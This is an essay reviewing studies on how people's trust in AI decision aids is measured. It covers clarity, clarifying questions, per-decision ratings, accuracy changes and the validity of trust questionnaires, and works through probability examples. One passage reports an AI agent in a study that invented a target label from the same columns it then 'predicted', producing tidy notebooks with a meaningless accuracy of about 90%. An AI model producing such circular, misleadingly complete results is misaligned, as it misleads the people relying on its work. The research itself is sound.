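But a clear layout can also expose a mistake. In the experiment with uninhabited vehicles, people who could see how the adviser had reached its scores were better at spotting faulty information. The pharmacist would have had a similar chance to spot the error if the aid had printed the date of the blood test next to its recommendation.

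Clarity can even be useful evidence if right answers tend to feel clearer than wrong ones. In the running example, the aid is right 90% of the time. Suppose its recommendations feel clear to the pharmacist in 95% of the cases where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. The probability that a clear recommendation is right is then

(0.95 × 0.90) ÷ (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10) = 94%.

An unclear recommendation has only a 47% chance of being right, so it makes sense for the user to check those first. If wrong recommendations feel clear just as often as right ones, the chance that a clear recommendation is right stays at 90%, and its clarity gives the user no information about whether it is right. This may be more likely to happen when an aid writes every explanation in the same tidy form.

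*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* describes a case of tidy output with a serious flaw. Twenty professionals had 30 minutes to build a model, with an AI agent's help, to predict which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions noted. Without careful guidance, the agent tended to invent a record of departures from certain columns and then "predict" it from the same columns. The resulting notebook looked complete but reported a meaningless accuracy of about 90% or more.

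Eleven of the 20 notebooks contained this error. Two designers produced notebooks with every required part, but could not explain afterwards how the model worked and had not realised that the data did not record departures. None of the participants with little data-science expertise noticed the circular reasoning in their models, but two of the experts did. This is the kind of result to expect if Nguyen is right, but the participants were also short of time, and the study did not measure whether clarity stopped them from looking further.

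### Do people check less when an assistant seems to understand them?

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, using AI assistants that ask clarifying questions before they give advice. The researchers recruited 180 people online and gave each of them three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a group dinner. Every decision had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with a preference the participant was free to settle. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the assistant's recommendation. The others saw a recommendation immediately.

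For each participant, one recommendation met all the requirements and two broke one requirement each. In one scenario, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether she would rather install it herself, and then recommend an otherwise suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants had instructions to compare each recommendation with the requirements, which stayed on the screen.

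| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Trust in the assistant | No significant difference | No significant difference |

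All the numerical differences in the table were statistically significant. People who had answered questions felt better understood, spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations, including faulty ones. But they didn't trust the assistant detectably more on any of the three trust questions (all p ≥ 0.14). They also didn't find the recommendations significantly less demanding to evaluate, so a feeling of ease probably doesn't explain why they checked less.

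The questions raised acceptance of sound recommendations by 15 percentage points and of faulty ones by 13, so people told the two apart about as well as before. Some of the increase probably came from recommendations that suited people better, since those who had answered the questions asked for changes because of their preferences less often (11% against 19%).

Comparisons within the group that answered questions give better evidence of misplaced acceptance. These participants accepted 60% of recommendations when the fault was in a part of the decision they had discussed with the assistant, and 43% when it was in the part they had not discussed. They also pointed out the fault less often when they had discussed that part (23% versus 37%). A participant who had told the assistant that she wanted to install the lock herself may have felt that installation was settled, even though the delivery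 date still did not meet her requirement.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that when people answer a question and see their answer reflected in the advice, that part of the task feels resolved. This resembles Nguyen's claim that clarity gives people a reason to stop inquiring. But the advice matched people's stated preferences on the parts they had discussed and followed a random preference on the remaining part, so the experiment could not separate the effects of being asked and of getting advice that fitted. Having already thought about the options may also have helped people read the recommendations faster.

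The experiment also did not measure decisional clarity directly, since participants were not asked whether they knew which option they wanted and why. The closest question was whether they had been able to communicate clearly what mattered to them, and the answers were almost identical in the two groups (5.5 and 5.6). The results therefore support the narrower claim that people can feel understood and check less without reporting more trust in the system.

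Among those who had answered questions, 81% agreed to some degree that being asked had made them trust the final response more. Without a comparison group, an evaluator could easily have taken this as good evidence that the questions raised trust. This result and the group comparison can both be true, since the 81% figure concerns trust in a particular response and the comparison concerns trust in the assistant in general. But people may also be poor judges of what has changed their trust.

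### Does certainty go with trust?

In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022) found no link between how certain people felt about their decisions and how much they trusted an aid. Such a link might appear if people readily took their own certainty as a sign that the aid was reliable. The study asked 494 people in the United States without medical training to read about a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes. Participants decided whether he needed professional care or could look after himself, and rated their certainty from 0 to 100. They then saw advice from a mock symptom checker, which always contradicted them, and decided again before completing a 12-item trust questionnaire.

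Certainty in the first decision explained only about 0.1% of the variation in trust, but it did help predict whether people switched to follow the advice. Each extra point of certainty multiplied the odds of switching by 0.966, so someone who was ten points more certain had about 29% lower odds. Even so, 78% of all participants switched, including 19 of the 34 who had said they were completely certain. People could evidently hold firmly to their own view without trusting the aid any less.

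This result does not fit well with the idea that people judge an adviser by their own confidence. A single disagreement may have been too little to affect participants' trust. Most had also sided with the aid by the time they rated it, and may no longer have thought it was wrong.

The trial is a weaker test of whether clarity raises trust. Kopka and colleagues compared trust with how certain people felt before they saw any advice, so the aid could not have produced that certainty. The aid also never agreed with anyone, so the trial left out the case in which users seem most likely to give it credit, when it recommends what they already believe.

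Trust may also come first and make people feel sure. In the study of the employee data, participants with more prior trust tended to be more confident in their notebooks afterwards (ρ = 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank order), although prior trust had no detectable link with the notebooks' quality. Because this trust came before the work, confidence in the finished notebook cannot have caused it. More trusting participants also tended to be more satisfied with using the AI (ρ = 0.53).

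The study had only 20 participants, all from one company, so it could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and quality. It also does not prove that trust produced the confidence. Participants with more data-science expertise tended to trust AI more (a correlation of 0.51), and their experience may have given them other reasons to feel confident.

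## Is trust reported during a task the same as a judgement of reliability?

An evaluator can ask a pharmacist whether she trusts the recommendation on her screen or the aid that produced it. The evaluator chooses separately whether to ask after every prescription or once at the end of the day. "How much do you trust this system?" is about the whole aid even when it is asked after a single prescription. An evaluator who confuses what a question is about with when it is asked may mistake a rating of one recommendation for a judgement of how often the aid is right.

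Lee and See divide the specificity of trust into two kinds. Functional specificity is how much a person's trust differs between parts of a system. A pharmacist with high functional specificity might rely on the aid's dose checks but be wary of its drug interaction warnings, while one with low functional specificity would trust both equally. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in the system over time. If the aid loses access to recent blood tests for one morning, a pharmacist with high temporal specificity will trust it less that morning and regain trust in the afternoon, while one with low temporal specificity will adjust their trust only after lasting changes. In-task ratings can reveal a bad morning only if users' trust has high temporal specificity, whereas an overall reliability rating is meant to average over good and bad mornings.

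### The chance that one recommendation is right

Even a perfectly rational user should trust some recommendations more than others. Suppose the pharmacist works out her own answer before she looks at the aid's, and the two agree. If she is right with probability p and the aid with probability q, and there are only two options, the chance that the recommendation is right is

pq ÷ (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

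The top line is the chance that both are right. The bottom line adds the chance that both are wrong, which is the only other way they can agree. In the running example, this gives 0.855 ÷ 0.860 = 99.4% on easy cases and 0.54 ÷ 0.58 = 93.1% on hard ones.

When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the aid is q(1 − p) ÷ (q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)).

| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
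|---|---|---|
| How often user and aid agree | 86% | 58% |
| Aid is right when they agree | 99.4% | 93.1% |
| Aid is right when they disagree | 32.1% | 85.7% |
| Aid is right overall | 90% | 90% |

So the pharmacist has good reason to trust a recommendation she agrees with more on an easy case than on a hard one. The aid is equally reliable on both, so the extra assurance comes from her own knowledge. She or her manager would be wrong only if they treated that higher trust as a judgement of the aid's reliability.

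As the bottom row of the table shows, this cannot explain a higher average rating across all recommendations. If she rated every recommendation by its chance of being right, very low ratings after disagreements would offset her high ratings after agreements on easy cases, and her average would be 90% on both kinds of day.

Easier cases can raise an average trust rating that covers only some of the aid's recommendations. Suppose the software asks about trust only after the pharmacist accepts a recommendation. On easy cases, she should keep her own answer when the aid disagrees, so the recommendations she accepts are right 99.4% of the time. On hard cases, she should accept the aid's answer even when it differs from hers, and those recommendations are right 90% of the time. A median would also rise, because most of her ratings follow agreements on both easy and hard days. The hospital whose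 trust score rose between January and June should therefore check which recommendations the ratings covered before drawing conclusions about the aid or its users.

### How trust changes after each decision

Real users do not calculate these probabilities. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how trust changes from one decision to the next. The researchers showed 75 people 150 pictures, then gave them 40 pairs of images and asked which image in each pair they had seen before. Participants chose an image and rated their confidence. They then saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. After each pair, they rated their trust in the aid on a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", scored from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

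| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust rose when the aid was right and fell by a larger amount when it was wrong. The size of the change also depended on the person's own answers. A correct recommendation raised trust more when it led someone to change a wrong first answer to the right one than when it confirmed a first answer that was already right (p < 0.001). An incorrect recommendation lowered trust more when it led someone to give up a right answer than when they ignored it (p = 0.01), although the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases.

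These averages suggest that easy cases would build trust more slowly than hard ones. If the pharmacist keeps her own answer when she and the aid disagree on an easy case, but switches to the aid's answer on a hard one, her trust would rise by about 0.7 points per easy case and 0.9 per hard case, because the aid corrects her mistakes more often on hard cases. The difference is small, and the calculation uses numbers from a memory test. It also applies only if she learns after each case whether she was right. Without that feedback, she may judge the aid by whether it agrees with her, which would build trust faster on easy cases.

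The changes were small for a 100-point scale, which suggests that participants were adjusting a running impression of the aid. Yang and colleagues describe a similar result from an older experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Their trust on each trial depended partly on their trust on the previous trial, as well as on the plant's output and whether a pump had failed. By contrast, the trainee teachers rated their trust in each prediction, and their ratings were higher by more than a quarter of the scale when the AI agreed with them. The two experiments differed in many ways, but the wording of the question probably explains some of the contrast, since participants rated their trust in the aid in one and in a single prediction in the other.

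Yang and colleagues also gave participants two longer trust questionnaires after the last decision.

| Aid's accuracy | Trust after the 40th decision | 12-item questionnaire | 8-item questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

All three measures put the aids in the right order, but the size of the gap varied. The last in-task rating was 17 points higher for the 80% aid than for the 70% aid, while the questionnaire scores were only three or four points higher. With about 25 people per group and widely spread answers, some of this discrepancy may be chance. The researchers did not report how closely each person's last rating matched their questionnaire scores, so agreement between the group averages is the only evidence that the measures capture the same thing.

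Neither questionnaire measures only how reliable users judge the aid to be. One includes whether the aid is "deceptive", and the other includes faith in how it will cope in future. People who tended to trust machines before the experiment also gave higher ratings at the end, both on the 40th decision and on the questionnaires, despite having received feedback on 40 decisions. Two users with the same experience of an aid can therefore give different trust ratings because they started with different attitudes.

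### When the advice gets worse and then recovers

Changing the aid's accuracy is a better test of what an in-task rating measures, because trust in the aid's current advice should recover when the advice improves again. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), researchers at Paderborn University ran four versions of this experiment, with 131 participants in total. Some people sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were real or AI-generated. Everyone first did the task alone and then, on a later occasion, with advice that supposedly came from an AI.

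The advised session had nine blocks of 24 images. The advice had a 90% chance of being right in the first three blocks, then 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three. Participants rated their trust and distrust on seven-point scales after every second block and after the last one.

Trust had fallen and distrust had risen by the third rating, which came after the two worst blocks, and neither returned to its earlier level once the advice improved. (The paper's abstract describes a rise in trust and a fall in distrust, but its results and conclusion report the opposite.) People's performance with the advice did return to its earlier level. By the end, participants reported using the advice about as much as at the start, but trusting it less.

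The researchers explain this by the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is easy to lose and hard to regain. The memory experiment supports the principle, since an error there lowered trust nearly three times as much as a correct recommendation raised it. But at 90% accuracy, correct recommendations outnumber errors by nine to one, so with effects of that size trust would still have risen during the last three blocks. Asymmetry can explain a slow recovery better than the lack of one, unless errors lowered trust far more in the Paderborn experiments.

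Contrast with the earlier advice cannot have been the main influence on people's trust. An accuracy of 90% might seem impressive after advice that was right less than half the time, and so might raise trust above its starting level, but trust stayed below that level.

A simpler explanation is that people took the question to be about the whole session. "How much do you trust AI advice?" does not specify a period. Someone who took it to mean all the advice so far should have given a lower rating at the end than at the beginning.

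| Rating given after | Expected accuracy since the last rating | Expected accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|
| Block 2 | 90% | 90% |
| Block 4 | 82.5% | 86% |
| Block 6 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Block 8 | 90% | 79% |
| Block 9 | 90% | 80% |

The reported trust looks more like the right-hand column, which falls and recovers only a little, than the middle column, which recovers completely. On this reading, the participants had judged the aid's overall record reasonably, and their trust had low temporal specificity. Their use of the advice may have followed its current quality.

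This explanation is an inference from the experiment's schedule, and the evidence cannot settle whether it is right. The researchers did not ask participants how accurate they thought the advice was, or check whether they could judge its accuracy. Performance is also an imperfect sign of how much people used the advice, because practice could have partly made up for relying on it less. It would have helped to ask participants how often the advice had been right since their last rating, and how often since the start.

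### Do ratings of the parts and the whole move together?

If users can judge one part of a system separately from the whole, a fault in that part should lower some ratings but not others. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with an AI that identified photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. The AI stated its confidence in each answer as a percentage. It was right 70% of the time for all participants, but its stated confidence averaged 60% for some, 70% for others and 80% for the rest. After ten photographs, participants rated their trust in the AI's predictions, its confidence scores and its overall capability on separate seven-point scales.

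In the first experiment, 126 people received no feedback, and most did not notice when the AI's confidence scores were too high or too low. None of the three ratings differed significantly between the groups. In the second, another 126 people learned before they started whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither. They also learned whether each of their final answers was correct and, after the tenth photograph, how accurate the AI had been. About three-quarters of those with an overconfident or underconfident AI recognised this.

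| Second experiment, average trust (1 to 7) | Accurate confidence scores | Scores too high | Scores too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the confidence scores | 4.92 | 4.18 | 4.26 |
| In the predictions | 5.01 | 4.42 | 4.42 |
| In overall capability | 4.91 | 4.21 | 4.28 |

Only the confidence scores were faulty, but trust in the predictions fell almost as much as trust in the scores. Li and colleagues call this concerning because the predictions were equally accurate in every group. Participants had also seen the accuracy figure. Their trust had what Lee and See call low functional specificity, meaning that it differed little between parts of the system.

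The participants' answers were partly defensible. The scale for trust in predictions included the statement "I believe the AI uses appropriate methods to reach predictions", and someone who has heard that an AI misjudges its own certainty might reasonably doubt its methods. Ten photographs are also too few to establish an accuracy of 70% with much precision. Still, an evaluator who saw only the middle row of the table would have wrongly concluded that some of these AIs made worse predictions than others.

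People's general trust can also differ from their trust for particular uses. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, studied how warnings affect people's trust in chatbots for health information. Of their 500 participants, 116 saw only the usual short disclaimer, and the others read a set of cards about the risks, with examples. All participants then viewed the same five conversations between a chatbot and someone with a health question. The cards lowered general trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect (d = −0.45).

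The researchers also asked people to rate how comfortable they would feel using a chatbot, and separately a search engine, for each of five purposes. They subtracted the search engine rating from the chatbot rating.

| Purpose | Effect of the risk cards on preference for the chatbot (d) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Help with living with a condition or impairment | −0.30 | 0.008 |
| Answers to medical questions | −0.29 | 0.006 |
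| Therapeutic support | −0.25 | 0.055 |
| Advice on a healthy lifestyle | −0.11 | 0.441 |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | 0.596 |

The fall in general trust did not reliably predict how people rated the chatbot for individual purposes. People still preferred it for companionship whatever they had read, perhaps because a false statement about medicine matters less to someone who wants company. But the two kinds of rating are not directly comparable. If the cards made people warier of everything they read online, comfort with search engines would have fallen too, and subtracting it would have hidden some of the loss of trust in chatbots. Participants also watched prepared conversations, so they were rating imagined use rather than reporting trust during a task.

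In *Assistant or Actor?*, students rated their trust in the agent OpenClaw after real tasks. Trust averaged 3.10 out of five for the email task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four. High stakes alone did not lower trust, which averaged 3.80 for checking which file to submit for a grade, a result the students could verify before acting on it. They also rated the agent as less successful with the email (3.70, against 4.30 to 4.80 for the other tasks), so some of the lower trust may reflect a judgement about its performance. The final survey had no question about overall trust, and a simple average of the five task ratings, 3.72, would hide the low score for email.

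The distinction matters over longer periods too. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The researchers point out that a driver may trust such a tool in general and still hesitate to follow it in a week when demand is especially uncertain. They found that some designs made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust in it was low. One used more cautious wording, describing the estimate as what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average. A manager who saw only that drivers were following the schedules could have overestimated how much they trusted the tool.

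### Beliefs that carry over from an earlier task

Asking directly about accuracy might avoid these problems. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) did so throughout the work, along with two short questions about trust. In the study, 240 people used what appeared to be one AI assistant for ten questions on each of three tasks, in varying order. The assistant answered 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about pictures correctly. Before each task and after every question, participants estimated the chance that the assistant's next answer would be correct. They saw the correct answer to every question.

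People's beliefs about the assistant carried over from one task to the next. When someone's estimate at the end of a task was ten points higher, their estimate at the start of the next task was about three points higher. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the assistant's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no detectable further difference.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational response. That seems too strict, because participants did not know that the accuracy levels were unrelated, and an assistant that fails at grammar might well be poor in general. Without other information, a modest adjustment is sensible, though these data don't show whether three points in ten is too much. Either way, the carry-over is a problem for evaluators. If a hospital tests an aid first on drug interactions and then on doses, the early ratings for doses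 will partly reflect how the aid did on interactions. Varying the order between users would spread this influence evenly across the tasks.

Participants also revised their estimates slowly. The researchers compared each change with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, using participants' own statements about what they would believe after a right or a wrong answer. On average, participants changed their estimates by about half as much as the formula required. An accuracy rating collected soon after an aid has improved or deteriorated will therefore tend to lag behind its actual accuracy. Slow revision might also have contributed to the lack of recovery in the Paderborn experiments, although it should have made the earlier fall smaller too.

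General attitudes still influence people's answers when they are asked about accuracy. Before participants had seen the assistant answer anything in a task, those who scored one point higher on a five-point measure of their tendency to trust automation expected the assistant to be right about eight percentage points more often.

These results seem at odds with those for OpenClaw, where trust dropped sharply for one task. *Assistant or Actor?* suggests that both could be true because users may carry a general sense of a system's competence from task to task, while the control they want depends on each task's possible consequences. A student can expect the agent to write a good email because it found the right file earlier, and still want to read the email before it goes to a professor. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants who thought the assistant more accurate were more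 likely to let it answer for them. That does not settle whether the explanation is right, because the researchers did not choose the tasks to differ in the consequences of a mistake.

### Does asking about trust change how people use the aid?

Frequent trust ratings give a more detailed record, but they may change the trust they measure. Psychologists have found that answering questions about a behaviour can change it afterwards, which they call the question-behaviour effect. A pharmacist who rates her trust after each prescription might start checking the aid's recommendations more carefully because the question reminds her that the aid could be wrong.

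Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, looked for this effect among 149 people who judged patterns of simple shapes with an AI's help. Participants answered a short or long trust questionnaire before either the first or the second block of decisions. Neither the questionnaire's timing nor its length affected how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took. Agreement was in line with what participants had heard about the AI's reliability, and it correlated only weakly with the trust they reported.

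This is reassuring about a single questionnaire between blocks, but less informative about a question after every decision, which gives users many more reminders. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. A comparison with about 75 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Evaluators who plan to collect ratings after each decision can check whether the question changes behaviour by omitting it for a random group of users and comparing how often the two groups follow the aid.

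Another option is to let users decide when to answer. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), 65 people directed a robot arm that put coloured blocks on a rack in a simulated space station. One of the robot's two programs always placed the blocks correctly, and the other made a mistake half the time. Participants could move a trust slider below the video at any moment or leave it alone.

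When people moved the slider depended mainly on how far the robot had got with its current block, and little on how much they trusted it or whether it had succeeded. That fits with people waiting to see the outcome before rating their trust, and it lets a researcher link a rating to a particular event without interrupting the work. But if a user leaves the slider untouched, her trust may be unchanged, or she may have been too busy to report that it had dropped. A missed report is most likely on hard cases, where an evaluator would most want to know about the drop.

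## Can trust questionnaires tell trust from ease and clarity?

Many evaluators measure trust with a questionnaire instead of a single question. Users rate several statements about the aid, and their average rating is their trust score. The score's meaning therefore depends on what the statements are about.

### What the statements ask

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", from 1 to 7. Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, from the same year, has 25 statements and is designed for systems that advise on decisions. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* reprints both in full. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman and colleagues reviewed these and several other scales and recommended eight statements,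 mostly adapted from earlier ones. The Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS) keeps only three of Jian's statements: that the user is confident in the system, that it is reliable, and that she can trust it.

The table sorts the statements by subject. Some could go in more than one row.

| Subject of the statement | Jian (12) | Madsen and Gregor (25) | Hoffman (8) | S-TIAS (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
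| Reliability or competence | 2 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Understanding | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease or speed | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Liking | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| General trust or distrust | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Familiarity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Hoffman scale includes a statement that the system is efficient because it works very quickly, and another that the user likes using it for making decisions. Suppose a pharmacist rates all eight statements at three out of five. The hospital then installs faster servers, and she raises her ratings for speed and liking to five. Her trust score rises from 3.0 to 3.5, although she thinks the aid is as accurate as before.

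Including speed in a trust questionnaire can be reasonable. If trust is the attitude that an aid will help someone reach a goal, a pharmacist with forty people waiting has reason to trust a slow aid less. But an evaluator who wants to know whether users judge the aid reliable should leave the statement about speed out of the average, or at least report it separately. Before settling on the wording of that statement, Hoffman and colleagues had looked at an older scale for cruise control that asked only whether the tool was "efficient at what it does", which could also mean that it does the job well.

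In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) measured trust by averaging participants' ratings of eight statements adapted from the Hoffman scale. Participants classified emails or birds with an AI's help, and some could correct the features the AI had identified. Making corrections takes time, so those participants might have rated the system as slower and had a lower trust score for that reason alone. To guard against this, Bogani and colleagues also tested each statement separately.

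Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire includes "It is easy to follow what the system does" and a statement about knowing what to do to get advice. *Metrics for Explainable AI* notes that both seem to be about usability. Other trust scales mention ease more directly. Adams and colleagues' scale includes "How easy is it to use?", and Chien and colleagues' includes "GPS is user-friendly" and a statement that GPS helps people finish tasks more quickly. If a study finds that scores on one of these scales correlate with ease of use, part of the reason is that the scale includes items about it.

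Jian's questionnaire has no items about ease, but it includes "I am familiar with the system". Familiar things are easier to process, so ease might affect the answer. Familiarity also doesn't show whether a user thinks well of the aid.

None of the four questionnaires has an item on whether the user knows what to choose and why. The closest is Madsen and Gregor's statement that the system "always provides the advice I require to make my decision", which they classify under perceived reliability. It closely resembles "I have enough advice to make a choice" from the Decisional Conflict Scale. A patient who feels ready to decide could agree with both statements without knowing how often the aid is right.

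### Consistent answers to different questions

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by reporting Cronbach's alpha, but a high alpha does not show that the questionnaire measures only trust. Alpha is high when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. It usually falls between 0 and 1, and Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire scored 0.94. Hoffman and colleagues argued that their scale must be reliable because its statements resemble those in scales with a high alpha. Even if they are right, their scale may measure more than trust.

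For *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) asked 320 people to rate two imagined decisions involving AI, one about a meal plan and one about a prison sentence. One group of three statements covered confidence in the process, wariness of it and liking for it. The group had an alpha of 0.90, which implies an average correlation of about 0.75 between the statements. People who liked the process also tended to say it worked well, so a researcher could combine the answers into a very consistent score without knowing whether it measured confidence or liking.

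Two other statements seemed much more alike: "It is easy to understand what this decision-making process does" and "I understand how this decision-making process works". Yet their alpha was only 0.11, which implies a correlation of about 0.06, and Ashoori and Weisz left them out of the analysis. One possible reason is that people can understand that a process sets prison sentences without knowing how it arrives at them. Questions about clarity could have the same problem, since a user may be clear about what the aid recommends but not about why she should accept it.

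### How to test whether two scales differ

To test whether a trust scale has discriminant validity with respect to ease, a researcher can give the same people a trust scale and an ease scale and calculate the correlation between the scores. The result will usually be too low, because people misread statements or tick the wrong box, and such random errors weaken the correlation. The usual correction is

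true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the trust scale × reliability of the ease scale).

Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that does not come from random error, which researchers often estimate using alpha. Suppose trust and ease correlate at 0.60, and their scales have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75. The estimated true correlation is

0.60 ÷ √(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.77.

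Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share. Trust and ease appear to share 36% of their variation based on the uncorrected correlation, and 60% based on the corrected one. They overlap a great deal, but even after correction, 40% of the variation in each is not shared.

The estimate is also uncertain. With 100 users, the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from about 0.46 to 0.71, or from 0.59 to 0.92 after the same correction. A small pilot study therefore can't settle whether the scales measure clearly different things, as the lower end suggests, or are almost interchangeable, as the upper end suggests.

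The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, uses the individual statements instead of the total scores. It asks whether statements from different scales correlate less than statements from the same scale:

HTMT = average correlation between trust and ease statements ÷ √(average correlation among trust statements × average correlation among ease statements).

Suppose each scale in the example has three statements. On average, trust statements correlate with one another at 0.57, ease statements with one another at 0.50, and trust statements with ease statements at 0.41. The ratio is 0.41 ÷ √(0.57 × 0.50) = 0.77, the same as the corrected correlation. A ratio near 1 means trust statements correlate with ease statements about as strongly as with one another. Researchers use different upper limits for an acceptable ratio, often between 0.80 and 0.90.

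Factor analysis can show which statements belong together by finding groups whose answers vary together. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher looks for these groups in the data. In a confirmatory analysis, she specifies them in advance and checks how well they fit. To test whether trust and ease are separate, she would compare a model in which every statement reflects one general opinion with a model that has separate factors for trust and ease. If "works very quickly" fitted better with the ease statements, she would have good reason to remove it from the trust score. The study would need to include enough ease statements to form a factor.

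### Why a high correlation does not settle the question

Trust and ease scores usually come from the same person filling in the same form in the same mood. Some people agree with almost any statement, and others rate everything highly after a pleasant session. These habits can make the two scores correlate even when the opinions behind them are unrelated, a problem researchers call shared-method bias.

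Suppose trust and ease are unrelated, but mood accounts for 30% of the variation in each score. The scores will correlate at 0.30. Correcting for unreliability increases the error, raising the estimate to 0.39 with the reliabilities in the example, because the correction treats the effect of mood as a real connection between trust and ease.

Asking about trust and ease on different days or in different formats reduces this bias, though a delay also gives people time to forget how the task felt. Researchers can also compare trust ratings with a measure that isn't a rating, such as how long the task took.

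Two different things can correlate strongly even without any bias. Tall people tend to weigh more, for example, but height and weight are still separate measurements. Trust and ease may likewise rise together because a good aid produces both.

### What the validation studies compared

In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested Jian's questionnaire on 1,485 people. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and another of an automated vehicle. One system worked well and the other failed. For example, the failing chatbot told the user that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing vehicle appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants completed Jian's questionnaire, along with a scale of trust in the particular situation and a list of positive and negative feelings.

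Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues found that two factors fitted the answers better than one, with the five negative statements measuring distrust and the other seven measuring trust. They advise against combining all 12 statements into one score. However, they acknowledge that people may respond differently to negative statements simply because of the wording. This could create a second factor even if distrust were only the absence of trust. The two-factor model also missed the usual standard on one of their three main measures of fit (its RMSEA was 0.103, and the target was below 0.06).

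| | Trust score | Distrust score |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | −0.70 | – |
| Trust in the particular situation | 0.85 | −0.78 |
| Positive feelings | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| Negative feelings | −0.32 | 0.46 |

Trust was clearly different from feeling good. It was much harder to distinguish from trust in the particular situation, because the two correlated at 0.85, and correcting for unreliability would make the correlation even higher.

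These correlations are stronger because they combine ratings of systems that worked with ratings of systems that failed. The chatbot's average trust score was 4.57 when it worked and 2.00 when it failed, while distrust was higher when it failed. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the correlation between trust and distrust was only about −0.46 among people who saw the same video. An evaluator who tests trust against ease should therefore also calculate the correlation separately for each version of the aid.

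Scharowski and colleagues did not measure ease or clarity. Their participants only watched the videos, so they had no task or choice of their own to rate.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) compared Jian's statements in two studies and built the S-TIAS from the three that agreed most closely with the rest of the questionnaire and best predicted whether people intended to use the system. This method selects statements that resemble other trust statements, but it doesn't check whether they resemble statements about ease. The short scale had an alpha of 0.97, so people gave nearly the same answer to all three statements.

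They then tested both versions against people's general tendency to trust humans or machines and their intention to use the AI assistant described to them, but not against ease, workload or clarity. In one study, they varied the assistant's integrity instead of its performance. The S-TIAS score was lower when integrity was low, even though none of the three statements mentions integrity. The scale may be measuring a broad opinion of the system. If so, an easy task could raise the score by improving that opinion, but the researchers did not test this.

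Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing ease in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*. They surveyed 1,546 people in China and the United States on 72 statements to find which ones belonged together. They kept 22, in four groups: emotional trust, competence, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. They then checked the result on another 1,426 people.

The statement "The AI is efficient in that it works very quickly" was grouped with five others under competence, but it had the weakest connection to the group. The competence factor explained 32% of the variation in answers about speed, compared with 62% for answers about reliability. So people who thought the AI was competent also tended to call it quick, but their answers about speed were a poor indicator of how competent they thought it was.

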